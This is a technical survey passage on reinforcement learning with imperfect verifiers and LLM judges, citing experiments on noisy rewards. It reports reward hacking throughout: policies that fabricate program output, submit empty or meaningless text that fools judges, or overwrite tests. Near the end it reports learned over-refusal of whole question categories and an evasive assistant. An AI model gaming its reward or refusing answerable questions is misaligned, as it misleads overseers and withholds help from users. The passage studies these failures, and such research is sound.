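*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) described the general pattern for learned reward models before verifiable rewards became common. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of this line of work, a policy eventually over-optimises a learned proxy, meaning the proxy's score goes up while the quality it stands for gets worse.

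### When only the doubtful responses are right

In the reverse case, the doubtful 1% are the only correct responses. This could happen if the policy writes every correct answer in a notation that the checker cannot parse. Rejection then gives every response a reward of 0, so the policy stays right 1% of the time, however long training runs. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 is right 60% of the time under half credit and more than 99% of the time under acceptance. The reward gap also reveals the problem with rejection, since u1 is 1 and the gap is 1 − u1 = 0.

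Rejection does much less harm if the policy can clearly succeed in another way. Suppose that 10% of reference responses are right and readable, another 10% are right but unreadable, and the rest are clearly wrong. Under rejection, the optimal policy writes readable, correct answers more than 99% of the time. The share of correct answers that are doubtful falls from half to almost none, although the checker has not improved.

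When the policy can control whether a response is doubtful, optimisation tends to make doubtful responses rarer if they are rejected by default and more common if they are accepted. This is a reason to reject by default, but it holds only if the policy produces at least some clear successes to reinforce.

### How much random error does training tolerate?

When doubt is random, as with the stalled server, the policy has nothing to exploit. If the server times out on 30% of responses regardless of quality, J is 0.7 under either extreme. Experiments with random noise are therefore a fair guide to how a default rule performs in this situation, but not when the doubt depends on what the policy writes. Most of these experiments flip correct verdicts at a chosen rate f, which gives J = 1 − 2f, so the theory predicts that training will work for f up to 50%.

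*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. The main experiment inverted the test results for every response in a group together, with probability f.

| Share of groups inverted | J | Average validation reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

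The losses at noise levels up to 20% are small but uncertain. There were only 90 validation problems, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points. The paper therefore doesn't claim a general threshold below which noise is safe.

Inverting a whole group is also mild noise. It reverses every advantage in the group but leaves their sizes unchanged, so at an inversion rate of f, the average advantage is 1 − 2f times its value without noise. Inverting the results of individual responses also changes how the responses in a group rank against each other. At a rate of 10%, the best validation reward fell from 0.900 without noise to 0.891 with whole groups inverted and 0.864 with individual results inverted. The 0.864 figure rests on only two runs.

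The paper also warns against concluding that precision (the share of passed responses that are correct) matters more than recall (the share of correct responses that pass). Its experiment with unequal error rates made two independent random decisions for each group. If the false-negative rate is a and the false-positive rate is b, the group's advantages are unchanged with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), reversed with probability ab, and zero otherwise. Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities, so apart from a negligible effect of formatting penalties, the experiment could not have shown which error is worse.

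A comparison of two language-model judges is also inconclusive. The policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached a best reward of 0.704, and the one trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 0.871. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. Its lower precision could be a result of the worse policy as well as a cause of it, because each judge was assessed only on the output of the policy trained with it, and precision falls when a policy writes fewer correct programs.

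In mathematics, Lv, Xie and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions (*The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, 2025). Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. It reached 75.85% with clean rewards and learned nothing with half of the questions flipped. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with 30% flipped. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slower learning and cannot explain the collapse.

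Some models may tolerate noise well because they depend little on the reward. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models already suited to a task could sometimes improve on it even with random rewards, whereas Llama-3.1-8B did not improve meaningfully in mathematics with such rewards. A random reward has a J of zero, so any improvement must come from something else. Results from a well-suited model can therefore overstate how noisy a training signal can be and still teach a model something new.

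The training set-up also matters. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) flipped verdicts independently, and Gupta and Joshi put the resulting losses at 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs used a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. They did not use clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a response. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the result with flipped verdicts by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the set-up.

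Errors in an answer key have different effects from flipped verdicts. With a wrong key, correct answers fail, but a wrong answer passes only if it matches the key. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy produces a matching answer, in which case training reinforces the mistake. If the policy doesn't produce one, the label is inactive and the data is wasted.

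This distinction may help explain two results that seem to conflict. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that a Qwen model tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science but degraded at 50% on graph problems. A Llama model degraded at 50% in mathematics and science. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise, with measurable losses at 20–30%. According to Gupta and Joshi, the second study used the model's own wrong answers as labels, so the policy could readily produce matching answers. The study also found that 16.4% of the labels it had intended to be wrong were correct. If undetected, such labels would make noise look less harmful than it is.

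Many real verifiers have a J well above zero. The error rates that Gupta and Joshi collect for mathematics imply values of 0.90 for a rule-based checker, 0.59 for a reward model and 0.50 for a language-model verifier. If these errors were random, all three could support training, according to the theory. But the rates were measured on fixed sets of responses and can change with the model that writes them. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's, which limits J to at most 0.17 on the stronger model even if every correct answer passes.

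## What happens when doubtful responses are rewarded?

The calculations for the KL-penalised objective suggest that the damage from accepting doubtful responses depends on whether the policy can learn to write more of them. Researchers have tested this by adding false positives to an otherwise perfect verifier, and by training against tests and judges that already produce false positives.

### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

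Egashira and colleagues used a task that a program can check exactly: adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In the main experiments, they trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They used a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, sampling four answers to each question and never repeating a question. With a perfect verifier, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 90%.

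They then introduced one kind of error at a time. Random errors passed 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or failed 20% or 50% of right ones. One systematic error failed right answers that used a common way of typesetting formulas, and another failed every right answer in English. Other systematic errors passed any answer close enough to the correct number, or any response that contained a chosen word. The chosen words represent any feature that could lead a lenient scorer to pass a response. The researchers also scored every response with the perfect verifier, so they knew the true accuracy throughout.

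The table shows how often the trained models answered 500 new questions correctly.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
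| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort training runs into four outcomes. A run is ideal if the verifier makes almost no errors. It is delayed if accuracy lags behind the ideal run but ends close to it. It plateaus if accuracy rises and then stalls at a clearly lower level, and it collapses if accuracy eventually falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delays, while systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapses. The pattern held with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. However, OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier randomly marked half of its correct answers wrong, which is a large gap to call a delay.

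The policies got around the systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, it initially rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo kept using English but inserted repeated words that confused the language detector.

The two trigger words had such different effects because different text came with them. To earn the reward for "Certainly", the policy opened with that word and then worked through the sum as usual. Once nearly every response contained the word, nearly every response passed, so the advantages were close to zero and learning stalled. Qwen's 64.3% is a weaker result than it looks, because the untrained model reached 53.3% with less random sampling. But the model hadn't lost the ability to do the task. With 16 attempts per question, it solved 90.0% of the questions at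 least once, compared with 91.0% for the model trained on a perfect verifier.

With "python", the policy wrote a short program it had no way to run and made up the output. The verifier rewarded this every time, and the policy stopped doing the arithmetic. Qwen solved only 4.0% of the questions, even with 16 attempts at each. Occasional scoring by the perfect verifier helped much less here than with the plateaus.

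These rules fired whenever the trigger appeared, but Egashira and colleagues also tried rules that fired only some of the time. When the "python" rule fired 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. When the rule fired 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it, and they trained almost as well as with a perfect verifier. This is probably because a wrong answer containing the trigger earned only 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earned 1. Once the policy could solve more than half of the questions, trying to solve them earned more reward on average than giving wrong answers with the trigger.

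### Predicting which errors cause collapse

Egashira and colleagues propose two predictors of the damage. One is how often the trigger appears in the policy's responses before training. The other is the trigger's conditional advantage, which measures whether responses containing it are better or worse than the policy's other responses to the same question:

conditional advantage of t = average true advantage of the responses that contain t

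The true advantage is the group-relative advantage computed with the perfect verifier's scores. Suppose two of four answers to a question are right. Each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. A phrase that appears only in the two wrong answers gets −1 from this group, and a phrase that appears in one right and one wrong answer gets 0.

To test the predictors, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that each appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's initial responses. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a verifier that passed any response containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern.

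| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Both phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau. They occur naturally in correct working, so the policy wrote them more often as it improved, until nearly every response passed and the policy had nothing left to learn from.

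When the conditional advantage was negative, the outcome depended on how common the phrase was initially. "Reason step by", which comes from the prompt's instructions, appeared in 12.8% of responses, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9%, and the policy stopped using it. If responses contain a phrase independently of one another, "Reason step by" would appear in about 42% of groups of four and "Let me verify" in about 22%. In the other groups, only right answers earn a reward, and right answers tend not to contain the phrase. This suggests that the rarer phrase can disappear before the policy learns to rely on it.

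Both predictors depend on the policy as well as the verifier. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was already tuned to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty rule had no effect. But accepting answers close to the correct number, which had made the base models plateau, made the tuned model collapse at all but the strictest tolerance. The researchers suggest that the tuned model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them put little pressure on it to improve.

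The verifier's initial error rate poorly predicted the policy's final accuracy. The verifier had accepted wrong answers within a range around the correct number, and in another test the researchers kept only the upper or lower half of that range. The verifier then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy ended up less accurate, especially with OLMo.

Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110. A policy that errs slightly in either direction is most likely to pass if its answers center on 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, that policy fails whenever its answer is slightly low, so it is more likely to pass if its answers center on 105. Both ranges reward imprecise answers, but the narrower one also rewards consistent overestimation.

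### Judges that accept empty answers

Language-model judges make exploitable errors even when no one introduces them deliberately. Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and failed 16.2% of right ones. They also report that a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, mostly made the opposite error, passing only 2.0% of wrong answers but failing 39.2% of right ones.

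These figures come from ordinary wrong answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or the stock opening of a solution. The judges received each question with its reference answer and had to output whether the response matched it. The table shows how often the output was yes across five sets of questions.

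| Judge | Average | Worst combination of response and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the problem, since Qwen2.5-72B judged 94.3% of the responses correctly on VerifyBench, a benchmark with human-checked labels. A larger judge wasn't necessarily safer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted far fewer empty answers than the 72-billion-parameter one.

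Zhao and colleagues also had the judge reason before deciding and took a majority vote over five verdicts. This lowered the larger Qwen judge's average to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked well in mathematics but much less well on open-ended questions, where the judge often needs the question to assess the answer. The best results came from fine-tuning a judge on 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers, which lowered the average to 0.1%. That test used fixed responses, so it can't show whether a policy in training would find a new weakness.

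The researchers discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. It had learned to write only the opening of a solution, which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently marked as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of its outputs were the same phrase.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, saw a similar failure with a more cautious design. Their pipeline first compared answers with the reference using fixed rules, then sent only the rejected ones to a judge. The rules almost never passed a wrong answer, so the judge was there to accept right answers that the rules had rejected for their unusual formats. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B as the policy and, at intervals during training, had GPT-4o grade a sample of 1,000 responses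 as an independent check.

With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters giving the second opinion, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks peaked at 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge for the task, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but the policy trained with it reached only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's scores fell, because the policy had started to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text that the judge accepted.

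The off-the-shelf judge had similar weaknesses, and in a separate test it accepted meaningless text about twice as often as the fine-tuned one. But the policy never exploited them. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. This can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that started from the same model learned to fool the fine-tuned judge. A third judge, which gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted almost none of the test attacks, and its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

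Chance can also determine whether a policy finds an exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026) in which ten training runs on mathematics problems differed only in their random seed. Five of them collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs and within about 170 steps.

False positives can increase without such an obvious collapse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak judge graded medical answers against a list of criteria. Gupta and Joshi report that among the criteria the policy newly appeared to meet during training, the share it did not actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. This share did not grow with a strong judge. In such cases the responses still look like serious answers, so a developer who watches only for short or garbled outputs would miss the problem.

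### When accepting doubt does little harm

Software tests provide the best evidence that false positives can be harmless. A program that has passed only a few tests is still doubtful, but most pipelines reward it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of rewarding such programs. It used MBPP, a public set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems for 400 steps, using either the original or the extended tests as the reward. Everything else was the same, and each version ran with five random seeds.

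The policy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than the policy trained on the extra tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 new problems graded with extended tests. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind. Before running the experiment, Zhang had set 1.5 points as the limit for a harmless difference, and the whole interval fell within that limit.

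Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives, the responses that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faults in the extra tests. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so training made only suspect programs more likely.

Even so, the share of false positives did not grow. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models and extended it to 800 steps, and again found no growth, although the test with one of these models could easily have missed a modest rise. The policy doesn't seem to have learned a trick for passing the tests. The untrained models already made most of the characteristic mistakes that the original tests let through, and on the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 genuinely wrong programs were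 different.

This fits the arithmetic experiments. A trigger word works on every question, so each reward for using it encourages the policy to use it everywhere. The gaps in these tests were specific to each problem, so a mistake that the tests missed in one problem would usually fail in the next. When correct and faulty programs both passed, they also received the same reward, so the update did not favour the faulty ones.

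This result may not generalise far. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and even with the better tests, training improved their scores on new problems by only about 2 to 3 points, so false positives had little improvement to reduce. A stronger policy might also find weaknesses that many test suites share.

Other policies had an exploit available and did not use it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges that used rubrics. The policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never found the other two. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could earn full reward by overwriting the tests. Only two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. But when researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained the exploit, two of the six began to use it within 100 steps of reinforcement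 learning, and their true performance collapsed.

The experiments suggest that accepting doubtful responses is fairly safe if the doubt is random, if the errors are specific to individual prompts, or if the policy rarely produces the feature that causes doubt and that feature tends to accompany wrong answers. An exploit that is rewarded only some of the time may also do little harm, provided that the policy can get more reward by answering correctly. Some loss is still possible in these cases. For example, randomly passing half of all wrong answers lowered the arithmetic models' scores by 3 to 6 points.

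Developers can check some of these conditions before training. They can sample responses from the policy, pick out the doubtful ones and have a more reliable checker grade them alongside the other responses to the same prompts. This lets them estimate how often each source of doubt occurs and its conditional advantage. A small sample can be enough. With 16 responses per problem, Zhang could predict fairly well which problems would produce false positives during training (a rank correlation of 0.80).

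However, a check before training can only find patterns the policy already produces. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the reward looked sound for about 450 steps before the policy began to exploit the judge, so a developer would have to keep grading fresh samples during training.

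## What happens when doubtful responses are rejected?

Rejecting doubtful responses avoids reinforcing them, but it also withholds reward from the good ones among them. Egashira and colleagues planted false negatives in their arithmetic checker, and these mostly just delayed learning. But real checkers and judges make such errors unevenly, tending to fail good responses that use certain notations or answer certain kinds of question, and a policy can learn which ones.

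### Checkers that fail correct answers

Rule-based checkers reject right answers far more often than they pass wrong ones. Huang and colleagues ran three widely used checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They treated GPT-4o's verdicts as correct, after confirming on 1,000 examples that these closely matched human verdicts. Almost all the answers the checkers passed were right, with precision of at least 0.98 on every dataset. The table gives their recall, the share of right answers that they passed.

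| Checker | Four mathematics datasets | General science |
|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.47 |

The Verl checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. Rules still miss some equivalences, such as a response of 45° when the reference is π/4.

Recall also falls as the policy gets stronger. The Hugging Face checker had an average recall of 0.92 on answers from two long-reasoning models, and did better on answers from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only strong models solve, because the rules misjudge answers to those questions more often. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in a verifier that works without reference answers. It rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct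 answers to the easiest quarter.

Many of the failures come from formatting rather than difficult mathematics. Xin measured how many equivalent rewrites of 4,990 reference answers four checker configurations accepted. A program that cleans up strings before comparing them accepted 95.2%. A checker that tries string, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn accepted 87.3%. The Hugging Face library accepted 79.9% with its default settings and 53.8% when set to read only plain expressions, and the two settings gave different results on 49.9% of the answer pairs. Spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93.0% of the failures under the default settings.

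That checker returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites, and all of those verdicts were correct. On the rest, it failed to parse the answer and returned nothing. These cases become false negatives only if the pipeline scores a missing verdict as zero.

Models don't produce all of these rewrites equally often, so a developer can't use Xin's rates to estimate how many of a policy's own answers will fail. Gupta and Joshi cite a more direct measurement, a review that found 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule-based checker were correct.

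Policies still learn from checkers that reject correct answers, though they learn less. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general science with the Hugging Face checker, which had rejected more than half of the correct answers in their test. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.4% to 41.4%. It reached 45.0% when a second model rechecked the rejected answers. In another study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, correcting false negatives raised the final score from 51.82 to 54.46.

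Rejections may do more harm because they cluster by prompt. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of the correlation. If the checker rejects every correct answer in a group, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

When a checker rejects an answer because of its form, the policy can change the form. Egashira and colleagues found that a policy can switch to Chinese if the checker fails answers in English. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that began adding the LaTeX command \boxed{} to get past the Hugging Face checker. Neither change necessarily makes the policy worse at mathematics. But a policy can't change the subject of the question, so if a judge fails right answers about a particular subject, and the policy can get some reward for not answering, training can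 teach it to stop answering questions on that subject.

### One judge at four levels of strictness

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied this by varying how readily judges accept an answer. In 814 training runs, they taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if it did not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. A typical run lasted 120 steps of GRPO with a KL penalty and used 750 questions. They then tested the model on about 750 others.

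Some runs graded answers against an answer key. Others used a judge that received only the question and the answer and returned a probability that the answer was correct. The researchers chose the probability above which an answer passed, so raising this threshold led to the rejection of more of the doubtful answers.

The judge's error rates determine when it pays to answer. Let q be the probability that the policy's answer is right, a the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts:

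expected reward for answering = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

Answering earns more reward than "I don't know" if this value is above 0.5. The table applies the formula to Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen judge, using questions about well-known people, places and works. The break-even column is calculated from the measured error rates, assuming the errors are random. The last two columns show what the trained policy did.

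| Answers the judge accepts | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Answering pays if q is above | New questions: right / wrong / "I don't know" | Known capitals of former states refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (default threshold) | 13% | 49% | 3% | 81% / 18% / 1% | 0% |
| 64% (as many as the answer key) | 26% | 18% | 57% | 68% / 6% / 26% | 42% |
| 49% | 42% | 6% | 85% | 50% / 2% / 48% | 88% |
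| 37% (strictest) | 56% | 2% | Never | 38% / 0% / 61% | 98% |

At the default threshold, the judge accepted nearly half of Llama's wrong answers, so guessing increased Llama's expected reward unless the guess was almost certain to be wrong. Llama therefore learned to answer nearly every question. It gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key. The Qwen policy gave 31, compared with 10.

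The particular mistakes that a grader rewarded hardly spread to other questions. Yue and Vance trained a policy with a grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions. It accepted only 35–36% of the wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance, so the policy had memorised the rewarded mistakes one question at a time.

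Yue and Vance made the judges stricter to teach the policies to abstain. They reworded the prompt to tell the judge to accept an answer only if it was certain the answer was fully correct, but this only increased the share of Llama's correct answers that the judge rejected from 11.2% to 12.6%. They therefore raised the threshold for accepting an answer.

Even a perfect judge must reject some right answers if it accepts fewer answers than are right. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it rejects at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's answers were right, so a judge that accepts 35% of all answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones.

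At the strictest cutoff, a right answer earned only 0.44 on average, less than "I don't know". If the judge had rejected answers at random, the policy would have earned the most by never answering. In 17 of 91 runs in which the researchers rejected right answers at random, the policy ended up refusing nearly everything. But with the strict judge, Llama still answered 39% of new questions, probably because the judges were much stricter on some kinds of question than on others. At this cutoff, they accepted about 80% of the right answers on the fifth of question types they favoured most, and 10% on the fifth they favoured least.

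### How twelve verdicts removed a category

The judges often failed questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia or the Ottoman Empire. Yue and Vance wrote questions about 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, and kept them all out of training. Before training, Llama correctly answered 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 of the others. After training with the strictest judge, it refused to answer 98% of those 187 but only 1% of the 65.

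At a high threshold, the answers rejected as doubtful include many that the judge rates as very likely correct. For example, the judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strictest threshold accepted only answers above 98%. On another set of questions, the judge also gave its own answers. Where it had rejected a policy's correct answer, its own answer was correct 67–81% of the time.

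Among its 750 training questions, Llama correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. To test whether so few verdicts could cause the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed grader that copied the rejections of a different judge. They then set the verdicts on the twelve capitals by hand and left the grader's other verdicts unchanged.

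| Of the twelve right answers, the grader rejected | Llama: unseen former-state capitals refused | Qwen: unseen former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is an average of two runs. The policies refused only 1–6% of present-day capitals in every condition. The effect was even clearer with a more lenient grader, which copied the Qwen judge's verdicts with the threshold set so that the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals when this grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. Each of these two conditions had three runs, and the two sets of results did not overlap.

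Part of the loss comes from strictness alone. Yue and Vance compared the strictest judge's policies with policies that abstained about as often but were trained on an answer key with random rejections added. After random rejections, Llama refused 54% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Qwen refused 18%. With the judge, they refused 98% and 82%. So random rejection accounts for more than half of Llama's loss at the strictest cut, but very little at the cut that matched the answer key, where the refusal rates were 5% after random rejections and 42% with the judge.

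The policies also separated former states from present-day ones more sharply than the judges did. Of the capitals that Llama had named correctly, one judge rejected 84% for former states but only 46% for present-day ones. After training with that judge, Llama refused 89% of the first group and 5% of the second. Yue and Vance point out that the policy has no access to the judge when it answers a new question. It can use only its own confidence and what it can recognise in the question, so a difference in the judge's rejection rates became a rule about which capitals to name.

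After training with the strict judges, the policy could still name most of the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama had to answer the questions it had refused, and it got 95% of the former-state capitals right. Qwen got 90%.

### Why the loss is hard to see

A developer would normally track accuracy and the abstention rate, but neither shows that a category is missing. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 that they knew how to answer, compared with 26.6 for policies that abstained equally often but were trained with random rejections. The judges changed which questions the policies refused but had almost no effect on how many.

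In the more lenient experiment with hand-set verdicts, Llama abstained on 8% of ordinary test questions when the grader accepted the twelve answers and on 6% when it rejected them. Its average reward, measured with the answer key, fell only from 74.1 to 71.4 out of 100. A developer who saw only these numbers would have no reason to suspect that Llama now refused to name 90% of the former-state capitals it had known.

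Adding more judges did not help either. Yue and Vance took a majority vote of five judges, made equally strict by accepting 35% of answers. The vote was better than the individual judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve capitals. After training with it, Llama refused 95% of the questions about former-state capitals that it could previously answer, and Qwen refused 85%. Although the judges came from different developers, when one rejected a right answer, at least two of three others rejected it too in 76–88% of cases. A looser vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve capitals, but the researchers did not train with it.

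A better-informed judge helped more than extra votes. When the grader was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, neither policy refused any capital it had known. The same was true when the 9-billion-parameter judge could see the reference answer. But when this informed judge was made strict enough to accept only 35% of answers, Llama again refused many former-state capitals. Seeing the reference answer does not prevent these refusals if the threshold makes the judge reject correct answers.

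Other categories can disappear in the same way. Yue and Vance noticed that the judges often rejected right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?", so they tested the trained policies on new questions of this kind. They kept only questions that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples before training. Policies trained with the strict judges refused 83% of these questions, compared with 42% for policies trained with random rejections and 3% for policies trained with the answer key.

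Developers can check for this problem before training by having the judge score answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, then counting the rejections for each type of question. At the two stricter cutoffs, the types with more rejections tended to be the ones Llama later refused more often (rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.50). At the cutoff that matched the answer key, the count barely predicted later refusals, so developers still need to break refusals down by type after training.

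These results come from a single preprint on short factual questions. Each comparison uses two to six runs, and their results sometimes varied widely. The 42% for Llama, for instance, averages runs that range from 10% to 68%. Three smaller policies showed the same tendency more weakly. The runs used a fairly strong KL penalty, and without one the policies' answers changed much more. The researchers changed almost nothing except the twelve verdicts, which is strong evidence that the verdicts caused the loss, but the finding may not apply to longer answers.

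### Responses that always pass

Policies drift towards "I don't know" when it earns more than an attempt does on average. Bottman and Oblomkov consider a response that always earns b and an attempt that earns r if the checker accepts it, which happens with probability p. In a group that contains both, GRPO on average favours the attempt if p × r is greater than b. In one of their experiments, a small model solved 70.1% of the school mathematics problems it attempted. If a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.5, an attempt is worth about 0.70, so attempting is better. If the checker also rejected 30% of right answers, an attempt would be worth only 0.49, and the policy would learn to answer "I don't know".

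Attempts that start slightly below this line sometimes persist, because training may raise p. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, since the attempts have to improve before the policy stops making them. As a control, they replaced the checker with random rewards of the same average value, which didn't favor better attempts, and every control run below the line collapsed. This may be why false negatives caused by notation are less harmful than those caused by a question's subject. The policy can raise its pass rate by changing the notation, but better answers won't help if the judge rejects every answer on the subject.

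Yue and Vance saw a general collapse when they used an answer key as the grader. On one question set, the key compared short strings and rejected 37–39% of right answers, across all kinds of question. Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions and scored lower than before training. Qwen said "I don't know" to everything in four of six runs. When forced to answer, these four models were right on only 4% of questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model. They had lost much of the underlying ability, unlike the models that had stopped naming former capitals.

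Rejecting doubtful answers works better when the policy itself is unsure. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". On average, policies trained this way scored within 0.2 points of those trained with the real answer key. They refused to answer only 9–11% of the questions about former-state capitals that they had known. The method did worse when the policy was overconfident. On one of the six combinations of policy and question set, it scored 3.4 points lower than training with the real key, because Qwen often gave the same wrong answer across samples.

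In safety training, a response is doubtful when it is unclear whether it could cause harm. A helpful reply about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix might look harmful to a cautious scorer, while a polite refusal almost never does. If the pipeline rejects every reply that might be harmful, refusing becomes the most reliable way to pass.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an earlier assistant that often refused to discuss controversial questions. After receiving a harmful request, it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. It behaved this way because human annotators had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

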